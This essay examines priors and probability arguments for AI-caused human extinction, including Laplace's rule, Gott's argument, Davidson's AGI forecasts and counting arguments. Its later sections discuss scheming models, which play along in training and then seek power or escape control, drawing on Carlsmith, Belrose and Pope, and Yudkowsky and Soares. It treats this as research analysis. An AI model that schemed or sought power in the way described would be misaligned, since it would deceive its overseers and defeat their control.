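For AI extinction, we have to decide when to start counting years. The count could start in 1956, when AI became a field of research at a workshop at Dartmouth College, or after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, when many people first took the danger seriously. It could also include all of the roughly 300,000 years that humans have existed, since AI has not wiped them out in any of those years.

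| Counting from | Years so far | Next year (Laplace) | Next 100 years (Laplace) | Next 100 years (Jeffreys prior) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 70 | 1.4% | 58% | 36% |
| Late 2022 | 4 | 17% | 95% | 80% |
| The origin of our species | 300,000 | 0.0003% | 0.03% | 0.02% |

The estimates for the next century differ by a factor of almost 3,000, although they all rest on the same historical facts. If we exclude the years before AI existed because it could not have killed anyone then, we must also exclude most of the years since 1956, because no chess program of the 1970s could have killed everyone. If only years with sufficiently dangerous systems count, the number of trials may be zero, in which case Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/2 for the first year in which such a system exists. Deciding which years count requires a view about what makes an AI system dangerous, which is part of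 a causal model.

The rule also assumes that the risk is the same every year. Each year that passes without extinction therefore lowers the estimate for the next one, from 1 in 72 now to 1 in 82 after another ten years. People who fear AI extinction expect the yearly risk to grow as the systems become more capable, so they would learn little about the eleventh year from ten uneventful ones.

### How long a trial lasts

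Before any trials, the choice of period matters as much as it did for the uniform priors over yearly and daily risk. The event has a probability of 1/2 of happening in the first year if we count the year as one trial, and 12/13 if we count it as twelve monthly trials.

The choice of trial length matters less when the record is long. Counting from 1956, the probability for next year is 1.39% with yearly trials and 1.41% with monthly ones. Counting from late 2022, it is 17% with yearly trials and 20% with monthly ones.

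*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, Epoch AI, 2022) gives the example of two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquake for a decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and gives the next decade a 2/3 chance of passing without an earthquake. Her assistant counts ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%, for the same chance. As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches 1/2.

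Their repair replaces trials with a constant hazard rate $\lambda$, so we no longer have to divide time into pieces. For the prior they begin with the log-uniform distribution, which is proportional to $1/\lambda$. After $S$ events in a period $T$, the probability of no event in a further period $t$ is

$$\left(1+\frac{t}{T}\right)^{-S}$$

They tried this on earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in Chile. Using only the three most recent, the chance of no further such earthquake before 2030 was 38% under their prior and 24% under Laplace's rule with monthly trials. Using the fourteen since 1906, the results were closer, at 44% under their prior and about 40% under Laplace's rule with yearly trials.

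For an event that has never happened, $S$ is 0 and the formula gives a probability of 1 that it never will. Sevilla and Erdil call this absurd and recommend adding one imaginary event, which changes the formula to $(1+t/T)^{-1}$. They reach the same formula by letting the trials in Laplace's rule become infinitely short. With $T$ counted from 1956, the formula gives a probability of 100/170, or 59%, for AI extinction within a century. They warn that the imaginary event makes low rates artificially unlikely, so the rule performs poorly when we have good reason to expect a long wait and have observed only a short period.

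Their formula no longer depends on the length of a trial, but that requirement alone doesn't determine it. Any prior proportional to $\lambda^{a-1}$, with $a$ greater than 0, leads to

$$P(\text{no event in the next }t)=\left(\frac{T}{T+t}\right)^{a}$$

and this is the same in years, days or seconds. The number $a$ plays the part of the imaginary events. Counting from 1956, the probability of AI extinction within a century is 59% for $a=1$, 36% for $a=1/2$ (the Jeffreys prior for a rate) and 8.5% for $a=1/10$.

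We could instead keep the log-uniform prior with the same floors as before, one in a million and one in a billion per year. Updating on 70 years without extinction lowers the probability from 38% to 10% with the first floor and from 25% to 6% with the second. The record excludes high rates, so the prior doesn't need a ceiling, but it doesn't limit how low the rate could be, so we still have to choose a floor.

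### The possibility that it can never happen

Laplace's rule assigns zero probability to AI being incapable of killing everyone, because a uniform prior gives zero probability to any single value of $p$, including 0. No amount of uneventful history can change that, and over a long enough future the probability of catastrophe, $m/(n+m+1)$, approaches 1. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, note that Laplace's rule illustrates this "confirmation problem", which has troubled many attempts to formalise learning from experience.

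In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a remedy, which Jeffreys adopted in a similar form a year later. It gives half of the prior to $p=0$ and spreads the other half evenly over the remaining values. After $n$ uneventful years, the probability that $p$ is above 0 has fallen from 1/2 to $1/(n+2)$, so the probability of the event within the next $m$ years is

$$\frac{1}{n+2}\times\frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

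Giving "AI can kill everyone" and "AI cannot kill everyone" equal prior probability is alone enough to lower the probability of AI extinction within a century from 58% to 0.8% when counting from 1956, and from 95% to 16% when counting from late 2022. Keynes rejected this equal division between a statement and its negation.

### Davidson's forecast of human-level AI

The most thorough attempt to repair Laplace's rule for an unprecedented event in AI concerned the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), not extinction. Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson asked how likely AGI's arrival by the end of 2036 would seem to someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since learned only how much effort went into AI research and that nobody has built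 AGI.

After 64 years of failure, Laplace's rule gives a 16/81 chance, or about 20%, of success in the next 16 years. Davidson considered this too high, because the same rule implies that the researchers of 1956 had a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. An ignorance prior doesn't reflect how rarely ambitious research projects succeed in their first year. The ten-year figure also changes with the length of a trial, from 91% with one-year trials to 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly ones.

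He therefore replaced the initial 1/2 with a first-trial probability, $1/N$. With one imaginary success, the chance of success on the next trial after $n$ failures is

$$\frac{1}{N+n}$$

Laplace's rule is the case $N=2$. We can solve the problem of trial length by choosing $N$ to fit an estimate that does not depend on trial length. Suppose we think a project like AGI has a 10% chance of succeeding in its first 20 years. Then $N$ is 181 for yearly trials and 2,161 for monthly trials, and both give the same forecasts.

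Davidson chose $N$ by comparing AGI with four reference classes. One consisted of ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to develop, and his 11 examples took a median of 75 years. He settled on a first-trial probability between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value, and called all the arguments for it fairly weak.

Besides using calendar years, he also defined a trial as a given increase in the total work done by AI researchers or in the computing power used for the largest AI systems. He expected both to grow rapidly, so many more of these trials would take place before 2036.

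| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-year | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The entries are probabilities of AGI by 2036. Davidson's overall estimate was 8%, within a range of 1% to 18%. He reached it by weighting the different kinds of trial and giving 10% to the possibility that AGI will never arrive. He said he chose the weights by intuition.

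Almost six of the 16 years have passed, and no system meets Davidson's definition of AGI yet. With yearly trials and a first-trial probability of 1/300, those years count as six more failures, which lowers the chance of AGI in the next year from 1/364 to 1/370 and the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 2.6%. Over the same period, AI systems learned to do much professional work that no system could do in 2021, and anyone who watched this would have raised their estimate. Davidson acknowledged that the framework excludes evidence about how close researchers are to AGI and how fast they are moving. In 2021 he thought such evidence should lower the near-term figures, because the best systems were not nearly as capable as AGI, but it now supports higher figures.

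A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to the framework, objected that it made no sense to speak of a clear-cut first trial. Another replied that Davidson relaxes this assumption, and that the first-trial probability and the reference classes behind it mostly determine the forecast. This reply defends the framework, but it also implies that the forecast comes from past cases rather than from ignorance.

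Anyone who applied the same framework to AI extinction would need a first-trial probability of extinction. Counting from 1956, a value of 1/300 gives a 21% chance of extinction in the next century, 1/1,000 gives 9%, and 1/100,000 gives 0.1%. Davidson could look at how long other ambitious technologies took when he chose a value for AGI, but anyone choosing one for extinction would have to pick from the reference classes that Narayanan and Kapoor found inadequate.

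### Gott's argument from the present moment

In 1969 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall, then eight years old. As Caves (2000) recounts in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, Gott reasoned that nothing made the moment of his visit special, so he had a 50% chance of being there during the middle half of the Wall's lifetime. At the beginning of that middle half, the Wall's future would be three times as long as its past, and at the end it would be a third as long. He concluded that the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting between two and two-thirds and 24 more years. The Wall fell 20 years after his visit, and Gott published the argument in *Nature* in 1993.

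The argument is the principle of indifference applied to our own place in time. Let $t_p$ be the present age of something and $t_f$ the time it has left. If we are equally likely to be at any point in its total duration $T$, then $t_p$ is at most a fraction $X$ of $T$ with probability $X$. In that case $t_f$ is at least $(1/X-1)$ times $t_p$. Writing $Y$ for $1/X-1$, we get

$$P(t_f\ge Y\,t_p)=\frac{1}{1+Y}$$

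Gott's formula gives something that has lasted for a time $t_p$ a probability of $t/(t + t_p)$ of ending within a further time $t$. It therefore has a 2.5% chance of lasting less than 1/39 of its past duration and a 2.5% chance of lasting more than 39 times that duration. Gott took humanity to be 200,000 years old, so his 95% range for its remaining time was 5,100 to 7.8 million years. The formula puts the chance of extinction within the next century at 100/200,100, or 0.05%. This figure covers every cause, so the chance of extinction from AI could be no higher. Sevilla and Erdil recommend the same formula for an event that has never happened, with $t_p$ as the period of observation.

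Caves, a physicist, tested Gott's rule on cases where we know the answer. Under the rule, someone who arrives at a stranger's 50th birthday party would have to give her a 50% chance of living past 100 and a 1 in 3 chance of living past 150. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves 2008) describes a bet that Caves offered Gott in 1999. Caves had collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. For each of the six dogs older than ten, he offered to bet $1,000 that it would not live to twice its age, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined, saying his rule applied only to a dog chosen at random from the sample. By 2008 all six dogs had died, and Caves would have won every bet.

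Gott's excuse contains the flaw that Caves identifies. Among many dogs of all ages, about half are in the first half of their lives. The rule holds for a dog whose age we do not know, but then it predicts nothing about how many years the dog has left. Once we know the age, all that matters is how long dogs live. If $w(T)$ is our prior for the total duration, the probability that something of age $t_p$ lasts at least $Y$ times as long again is

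$$\frac{\int_{(1+Y)t_p}^{\infty}w(T)\,dT}{\int_{t_p}^{\infty}w(T)\,dT}$$

Being at a random point in the duration has no effect on this. The ratio equals $1/(1+Y)$ at every age only if $w(T)$ is proportional to $1/T^2$, so Gott's predictions need that prior. It is also the prior for durations that results from a constant hazard rate with a uniform spread over all possible rates:

$$\int_0^\infty \lambda e^{-\lambda T}\,d\lambda=\frac{1}{T^2}$$

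Gott agrees with Sevilla and Erdil because they share this assumption. Caves considers the rule the best bet when we can't identify any time scale, and inappropriate when we can, as with dogs and people. For AI extinction, the speed of AI development is a relevant time scale. The argument also assumes that the present is not a special time, which people who worry about AI deny.

### Whether survival is evidence

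A related argument replaces time with the order in which people are born. The physicist Brandon Carter devised it in the early 1980s, and the philosopher John Leslie published it. Eastmond's *The Doomsday Argument, Consciousness and Many Worlds* describes it as the principle of indifference applied to one's position on a list of all the people who will ever live.

Suppose that about 100 billion people have been born so far and that the total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. We start with a 1% credence in the smaller total. If each of us is equally likely to have any place in the birth order, our place is a thousand times as probable under the smaller total. Updating on it raises our credence in the smaller total, and so in humanity ending relatively soon, from 1% to 91%.

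Eastmond reports an objection developed by Ken Olum and others. We know our position on the list, but we also know that we were born, which is a thousand times as probable if a thousand times as many people will live. The two factors cancel, so the credence returns to 1%. Caves makes the same correction for durations, since anything that lasts longer is more likely to be in progress when somebody looks. Eastmond accepts the objection for ordinary priors but argues that it fails for Gott's version, whose prior has no scale on which to compare population sizes.

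The evidence in the start-date calculations is also open to question, because anyone who examines the record will find that humanity has survived, whether the risk was high or low. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some outcomes leave anybody to observe them.

Suppose the yearly risk of human extinction from natural causes is either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million. The chance of surviving 300,000 years is about one in ten trillion under the higher risk and 97% under the lower one, so ordinary updating on our survival nearly rules out the higher risk. But if we condition on there being a living observer, the probability of finding an unbroken record is 100% under both, and our survival does not help us tell which is right.

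People who think survival does count as evidence can point to a prisoner who faces a firing squad of 50 marksmen and hears every shot miss. He could not have observed his own death, but he would be right to suspect that they meant to miss. Olum's objection leads to the same conclusion for humanity, because if our existence is evidence, we have to take into account that we were much more likely to be born if the risk was low. But someone who takes their own existence for granted has no reason to update. For them, Laplace's count of years survived stays at zero, and the probability of extinction within a century stays at 100/101, the absurd figure that a uniform prior on the yearly probability gives before any evidence. Ignoring survival as evidence therefore makes the choice of prior more important.

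Natural risks leave other evidence that this selection effect distorts less, such as the craters of asteroids too small to kill everyone. For AI extinction, the bigger problem is that the record is short and mostly irrelevant. Suppose we give equal credence to a yearly risk of 1% and one of 0.01%. Even if we count every year since 1956 and update in the ordinary way, our credence in the higher risk falls only from 50% to 33%. In most of those years no AI system could have killed everyone, so the update should be smaller still.

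## Counting possible AI goals

The ignorance priors discussed so far spread credence over outcomes, years or rates. A better-known argument about AI applies the same idea to an earlier cause, the goals that a superintelligent system might have. On this argument, humanity would survive only if the system pursued one of a tiny share of all possible goals, so the system will probably kill us. This is a counting argument, an inference from "most possible AIs have property X" to "the AI we build will probably have property X".

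The inference holds only if probability follows the count. If $G$ is the set of possible goals and $S$ the set of safe ones, then

$$P(\text{safe goal})=\sum_{g\in S}P(g)$$

and this equals $|S|/|G|$ when all goals are equally probable. Suppose one goal in a million is safe. Under equal probabilities, the chance of a safe goal is one in a million. If developers' methods make each safe goal a million times as probable as each unsafe one, the chance is about one half. Two people can agree on the count and still disagree by a factor of 500,000.

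### The space of possible minds

In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligent AI, asked readers to picture a map of all possible minds. All humans fit into a tiny dot, because members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ very much. Larger regions around the dot contain minds smarter than ours that we might still recognise as people, and whatever those minds could grow into. The rest of the map contains every other kind of mind, including AI systems that resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia.

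He warned against saying that all minds, or no minds, behave in a certain way. A trillion bits can specify about two to the trillionth power different minds, so any claim that all minds do something has that many chances to be false, and any claim that at least one mind does it has that many chances to be true. This argument undermines both "any intelligent machine would be kind to us" and "no machine could be kind to us", but it concerns only which minds are possible and leaves open which ones engineers are likely to build.

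Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his co-author on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, now defend a stronger claim, that very few ways of caring about humans lead to a future we would want. On the book's website, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* calls caring about humans in the right way "a narrow target". An AI system that cared slightly about people getting what they want might grant every wish, including somebody's wish for the end of humanity. It might lock in the values of the 2020s forever, or count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is possible to hit the target, but unlikely for people who are rushing.

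They also explain why training would not pick out the right goal. According to another page on the book's website, a system trained to paint a barn red may end up preferring bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks, all of which produce a red barn. They compare this with human evolution. Natural selection "trained" our ancestors to reproduce, but when sperm banks opened, few men rushed to donate, even though they could have had hundreds of offspring. In an informal online poll they ran, 48.9% of more than 1,500 people said they would not pay a dollar to have a million of next year's babies each carry one of their chromosomes. Unlike counting possible goals, this comparison provides a past case in which selection for one thing produced minds that wanted another. It is a single case, though, and developers can inspect and retrain their systems in ways that natural selection could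 not.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reaches a more modest conclusion. Power helps with almost any goal, so rational agents with most possible goals have a reason to seek it, and high intelligence does not guarantee any particular goal. The paper infers that before releasing a capable agent, we should not be extremely confident that it won't seek power. This rules out a one-in-a-billion credence that the agent will seek power, but allows 2% or 60%.

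### Carlsmith's strict and hazy arguments

The most carefully stated counting argument concerns scheming, which means performing well in training to gain power later. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asked how likely this is if developers train advanced systems by current methods. These methods use gradient descent, in which a program repeatedly scores the model's behaviour and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) in the direction that improves the score.

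Suppose a program rewards a model for collecting gold coins. To score well, a model that isn't scheming has to want gold coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer can want almost anything over the long run, such as paperclips, staples or happiness, because a model that understands its situation could pursue any of these by collecting coins now and seeking power later. So more possible schemers than possible non-schemers would score well, and we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument.

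He does not accept the argument as it stands, because it treats every high-scoring model as equally likely. He compares this to predicting where Bob will eat. If there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, and no others, indifference over restaurants gives a 91% chance that Bob eats Chinese food. But Bob may choose a cuisine first, and indifference over cuisines gives 50%. Training might likewise favour one class of models over another, however many models each contains.

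Counting goals also leaves out how strongly training selects among them. Almost no arrangement of car parts is a car, but factories still build cars. Carlsmith imagines $2^{100}$ schemer-like goals for every goal that isn't schemer-like, which is odds of about $10^{30}$ to one. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps would overcome those odds, and training a very large model may take more than a million steps.

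The steps would have to bear on the difference between schemers and non-schemers, however. By assumption, both score equally well, so in the language of Bayes' theorem,

$$\frac{P(\text{schemer}\mid\text{high score})}{P(\text{non-schemer}\mid\text{high score})}=\frac{P(\text{schemer})}{P(\text{non-schemer})}\times\frac{1}{1}$$

and the high score leaves the odds where they were. Only something else about training, such as a penalty for the extra reasoning that a schemer has to do, could change them.

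Carlsmith relies most on what he calls the hazy counting argument: a model could become a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think that training will avoid it. The number of ways still matters a little, since he would not give much weight to the possibility that a model performs well because it wants the laboratory's staff to get pay rises, although nothing rules that out either. He admits that the argument is unprincipled and wishes he could separate it into parts.

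His overall estimate was about 25% for a model somewhat better than humans, with coherent goals and an understanding of its own situation, trained on varied long tasks. He describes this figure as subjective and did not derive it from the count. It is also not the probability that AI causes human extinction, because a schemer would still have to escape human control, take power and use it in a way that killed everyone.

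### The parallel with overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied with a parallel argument that leads to a false conclusion. A neural network overfits when it answers its training examples correctly but fails on new ones. A network that generalises has to compute something fairly specific, while one that overfits can do anything outside the training examples. There are therefore many more networks that overfit, so by this argument we should expect training to produce a network that overfits.

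They put numbers on this with a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair is

$$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000}\approx1.10\times10^{430{,}100{,}828}$$

The training set had 992 problems, and about $2.75\times10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions get all of them right. Belrose and Pope report that the share of these functions that also get more than half of the other problems right is too small for standard software to compute, but we can estimate it by hand. A function chosen at random from this group has a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting each new problem right. Its chance of getting at least half of them right is therefore about $10^{-185{,}000{,}000}$, yet the networks in the experiment learned to add.

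The count also implies that larger networks should generalise worse, because they can represent more functions, but in experiments with suitable settings larger networks usually generalise better. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues to show that this is not because networks are unable to represent the bad functions. The experimenters trained networks to do well on the training data and badly on other data. These networks fitted the training data almost perfectly and did little better than chance on new data. Many of them lay close to the good network that ordinary training had found, which got 98.5% of the new cases right. Gradient descent therefore avoids the bad networks even though there are many of them.

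Belrose and Pope conclude that both counting arguments rest on the principle of indifference, which they consider invalid. Like Norton, they attribute its success with dice to the dice themselves. They add that the same reasoning implies a tumbling die could come to rest at any angle, even balanced on a corner. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, finds the same reasoning in creationist arguments. Creationists count the possible sequences of amino acids in a protein, show that only a tiny fraction would work, and conclude that working proteins can't have arisen by chance. Their count may be right, but natural selection doesn't draw sequences at random.

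The parallel with overfitting is much stronger evidence against the strict argument than against the hazy one. Anyone who spread credence evenly over functions was almost certain that the network would fail at addition, and was wrong. Someone who reasoned hazily might have given overfitting a 60% chance. That also leaned the wrong way, but people who say 60% should be wrong four times in ten, so one failure is only weak evidence against making such estimates.

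Belrose and Pope recommend a credence of perhaps 0.1% or less that scheming will emerge spontaneously. The failure of the counting argument does not support a figure that low, because it leaves us with no number at all. They also rely on claims about how networks learn. Networks seem to behave like collections of shallower networks, which would make long chains of reasoning difficult. They also favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly when it sees a chance to escape. These causal claims can go out of date. Current models work through long chains of reasoning by writing out intermediate steps, so the point about shallow networks is weaker than it was in 2024.

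### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith answered that it was reasonable to give overfitting substantial weight before anyone knew how large networks behave. Learning that they generalise should change our view of scheming only if the two are connected. Suppose we learn that Bob went golfing last week although his city has far more cinemas than golf courses. We can conclude that he likes golf, but we learn little about where he will eat unless some trait of his explains both choices.

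The overfitting result counts against scheming only if training favours some trait that networks which generalise have and schemers lack. One candidate is behaving the same way on training data and new data, but Carlsmith objects that a schemer pursues the same goal in both settings. Another is simplicity, but some people expect training to produce schemers because schemers' goals can be simple.

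He also asked what should replace indifference. If one of the 1,000 people in a town is a murderer and we know nothing else, most of us would put the probability that it is Mortimer Snodgrass close to 1 in 1,000, even though no one designed the town to work like a die. This is a fair challenge to anyone who rejects the principle of indifference altogether. It gives less support to counting goals, because the townspeople are units of one kind that can't be divided further, as Keynes's version of the principle requires. "Wants paperclips" can be divided endlessly, into wanting them soon or late, of steel or of plastic, and so on. Carlsmith acknowledged in his report that the space of goals is poorly defined and seems to be infinite, so it needs a measure rather than a count.

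He agreed with his critics that direct evidence about what training favours would matter far more than the merits of counting, and said that if he had such evidence, he would be happy to pay counting arguments less attention. A 2023 experiment by Langosco and colleagues, cited by a commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay, gives evidence of this kind. They trained a program to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the program kept going right and ignored it. The training had been compatible with two goals and had produced the wrong one, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. But when they put the coin in random places in a couple of percent of the training games, the program learned the intended goal, even though astronomically many other rules also fitted the new training games.

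Another commenter answered that such a program is far too limited to scheme. A system that understands its training can perform well whatever its goal, since the best way to pursue that goal is to give the right answers for now. More varied training games would not expose such a system. Results about generalisation in simple networks are therefore evidence against the idea that training usually instils an arbitrary goal, but they are of little use for judging a system that already has such a goal and hides it.

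### Whether friendly goals are rare in every space

The dispute resumed on LessWrong in May 2026, when a participant in a seminar on superintelligence compared counting goals to Bertrand's random chord, because "random" has no meaning in either case until somebody specifies how the draw is made. The participant also compared describing a complicated AI system only by its goals to a map projection. Greenland looks almost as large as Africa on a Mercator map, and a description by goals may similarly distort how much of the space of possible systems each kind takes up.

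A critic replied that there may be no uniquely correct space of possible goals, but friendly goals occupy a tiny share of almost any reasonable one, unless someone builds in a preference for them. In the critic's example, some of the possible parameter settings of a gigantic network would give a superintelligent system, and a vanishingly small fraction of those settings would give a friendly one.

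The writer called this "a counting argument about counting arguments", since "almost any space" is itself a claim about a share of something. The objection is correct, but the critic's claim is still more robust than the extinction probabilities calculated in earlier sections, where equally natural choices gave 7% and 99%, because friendly goals are rare under many natural descriptions.

Agreeing that friendly systems are rare among possible ones doesn't show that we are unlikely to get one, because many things that exist are rare in the same sense. The writer gave the example of legs. Most DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce blobs of brain tissue with no legs, yet natural selection produced legs again and again. Cars, working proteins and networks that can add are also rare in any reasonable space of alternatives. If friendly systems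 are rare, we will get one only if something selects for it, and counting more carefully can't tell us whether training can do that.

The critic's figures illustrate this, though they were the first numbers that came to mind and were meant only as an illustration. The critic gave a random superintelligent network a 1 in $10^{9999}$ chance of being friendly. Starting from a network trained on human text raised this to about 20%, and further training might raise it to 50%. Almost all of the change comes from beliefs about training. Had the critic started at 1 in $10^{50}$, the last two figures could have been the same. The writer accepted that counting should give us some evidence, but less the further the count is from how developers actually train these systems.

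Yudkowsky and Soares would object to the comparison with legs. Selection acts directly on legs, because an animal without them gets caught, whereas training acts on a model's behaviour, and several goals may produce the same behaviour. This is the main disagreement, and both sides could investigate it by studying what trained models do in unfamiliar situations or what happens inside them.

### Whether an AI's goals are basic

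If the choice of space matters this much, we need a reason to privilege one. The philosopher Michael Huemer, whom Belrose and Pope quote, proposes that when one variable explains another, we should apply the principle of indifference to the explanatory variable and derive the probabilities of the other from it. In the climate example, the strength of the feedbacks explains how much the planet warms, so Huemer's rule would favour spreading probability evenly over the feedback parameter rather than over sensitivity. An even spread over the feedback parameter gave a sensitivity above 5°C a probability of 11%, compared with 56% for an even spread over sensitivity.

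His rule might also defend the argument about scheming against the comparison with overfitting. Suppose an AI system stores its goal in one part and uses a separate, general-purpose part to work out how to achieve it. The goal then explains the behaviour, so we may count goals but not behaviours. The argument about addition would be invalid because it counted behaviours, whereas the argument about scheming counted goals.

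Belrose and Pope do not accept Huemer's rule, and they argue that this picture of AI is wrong in any case. In their view, a network learns many habits that different situations trigger, and "its goal" is a summary people apply afterwards. A part that could serve any goal would be inefficient, because it would have to keep information useless for the current task. Networks trained as a whole for a task generally do better than ones assembled from reusable parts.

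They add that even an explicit internal goal need not describe what a system does. For example, a hospital program might ask a language model for many plans for an operation and pick the one that a second program rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. With enough plans to choose from, it would pick an odd plan that happens to get a good rating, such as repeatedly cleaning the operating room and never operating, rather than start plotting against lawyers.

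Carlsmith replied that explicit goals explain a good deal of human behaviour, as when a man buys a ticket to New York because he wants to go there. He argued that if AI systems become as strategic as people who reason about how to get what they want, their goals will be real enough for scheming to be possible. He added that if models have goals only in a much thinner sense, scheming becomes a far stranger hypothesis. Developers now sell systems that carry out long projects on their own, which brings AI closer to this kind of human planning than it was in 2024, though a system can plan well without one fixed goal behind everything it does.

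Even if Carlsmith is right about this, Huemer's rule applies indifference only to the most basic variables, and goals aren't among them. The training data, the scoring, the design of the network and its random starting parameters together explain which goals a model ends up with. Developers choose the first three, and a program draws the starting parameters from a distribution that the developers also choose. We already know these basic variables or could find them out, so we don't need indifference to assign them probabilities. We lack an account of how they lead to goals. That would take a causal model, so under Huemer's rule the probability would still have to rest on one of the usual grounds.

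### Priors that favour short descriptions

The other way to privilege a space starts from the idea that simple hypotheses are more probable. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff made this exact. Suppose a computer reads a program as a string of zeros and ones, and we produce the string by tossing a fair coin. The chance that the string begins with a particular program of $\ell$ bits is $2^{-\ell}$. A 10-bit program therefore has a probability of 1 in 1,024 and a 20-bit program about one in a million. The prior probability of a hypothesis $x$ is, roughly,

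$$P(x)\approx2^{-K(x)}$$

where $K(x)$, its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that describes it.

This is still the principle of indifference, applied to bits. Of all 20-bit strings, 1,024 begin with any given 10-bit program, because the last ten bits can be anything, but only one matches a given 20-bit program. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay therefore described counting and simplicity as two sides of the same coin, and argued that a proper count never implied that networks overfit.

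The addition example illustrates this. A table of arbitrary sums matches all 992 training problems with probability $19{,}999^{-992}$, or about $2^{-14{,}173}$. A program that adds always matches them, so even if it took 500 bits to write, it would end up at least $2^{13{,}000}$ times as probable as all the arbitrary tables together. Belrose and Pope suggest that simplicity arguments also predict overfitting, since a network could give a constant answer outside the training set. Carlsmith doubts that such a function is simple, and a calculation supports him. A program that added correctly on the 992 training problems and answered zero elsewhere would have to specify which problems those were. If they were chosen at random, that takes about 18,000 extra bits.

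So a description-length prior passes the test that an even spread over functions fails. It is less clear whether this prior favours schemers. Schemers can have almost any long-term goal, so training could produce one with a very simple goal. Carlsmith thinks this would shorten the model's description only slightly, because every advanced model will need concepts such as honesty or reward to understand the world, and giving it a goal may only require pointing at one of them. If a model has $2^{50}$ concepts, 50 bits are enough to point at any of them. At one parameter per bit, that is one part in 20 billion of a model with a trillion parameters.

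He compares this with the extra reasoning that a schemer does. If a model can take at most 10,000 steps of reasoning for each input, and deciding to play along takes at least ten, scheming uses about 0.1% of its reasoning. Representing a concept like honesty from scratch would take at most 0.0001% of its parameters. He therefore guesses that scheming uses a larger share of the model's resources than a simple goal saves, but calls this a toy calculation.

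Under Solomonoff's formula, the same 50 bits make a hypothesis $2^{50}$ (about $10^{15}$) times less probable, even though they are a trivial share of a network's capacity. Which of these comparisons is relevant depends on how gradient descent trades simplicity against other things, which can't be derived from a formal rule.

Description-length priors also depend on the language of the programs. According to the invariance theorem, for any two general-purpose programming languages $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $c$ such that, for every $x$,

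$$|K_U(x)-K_V(x)|\le c$$

To prove it, we write an interpreter for $V$ in $U$. Any program in $V$ then becomes a program in $U$ that is longer only by the length of the interpreter, and the same argument works in the other direction. The constant does not depend on $x$, so the choice of language stops mattering once there is enough evidence that distinguishes the hypotheses.

The theorem does not limit the size of $c$, and without such evidence the difference remains. Suppose two theories fit the evidence so far equally well, but one makes AI extinction 90% probable and the other 1%. If the pessimistic theory is $d$ bits shorter, its weight is $1/(1+2^{-d})$. In another language, the same theory might be $d$ bits longer.

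| Difference in length | Extinction probability if the pessimistic theory is shorter | If the optimistic theory is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| 1 bit | 60% | 31% |
| 3 bits | 80% | 11% |
| 10 bits | 89.9% | 1.1% |

Ten bits is little more than one typed character. A language could easily produce a difference of that size by having a short word for "misaligned optimiser" and no word for "institutional safeguard", or the reverse.

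Carlsmith notes that people often talk as though simplicity were an objective property that every language captures imperfectly, and he prefers not to assume this. For trained networks, he suggests measuring simplicity by counting the parameters a network needs, since parameters are a resource that training has to allocate. This is sensible because the network's design supplies the language. Theories about the future of humanity come with no such language, so somebody has to choose one.

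### When safe years fit both theories

The table assumed that both theories fit the evidence equally well. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay of February 2026, argues that this is our real situation. It calls a probability canonical if reasonable scientific frameworks converge on it given the available evidence. The probability of an asteroid catastrophe is canonical, because observations of orbits bear directly on it and bring different initial estimates into agreement. The probability of an AI catastrophe is not, according to the essay, because optimists and pessimists both expected another year without one. If the likelihood ratio stays near 1, the posterior odds stay near the prior odds, which depend on the language a person finds natural for describing the future.

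The essay illustrates this with an exchange between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Bostrom compared building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and Yudkowsky answered with a parable about an approaching asteroid. If each man's concepts were made into a programming language, a different future would be simple to describe in each. The pairing is only an illustration, since Bostrom's paper takes the probability of catastrophe as an input and considers values from 1% to 99%.

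New evidence might even push the two sides further apart when both update correctly. If a company's new model discovered many security flaws in software, a pessimist might conclude that capabilities are growing faster than control, while an optimist might expect the news to prompt regulators to act. The essay does not conclude that any number is as good as another, because the invariance theorem limits how far apart two languages can be.

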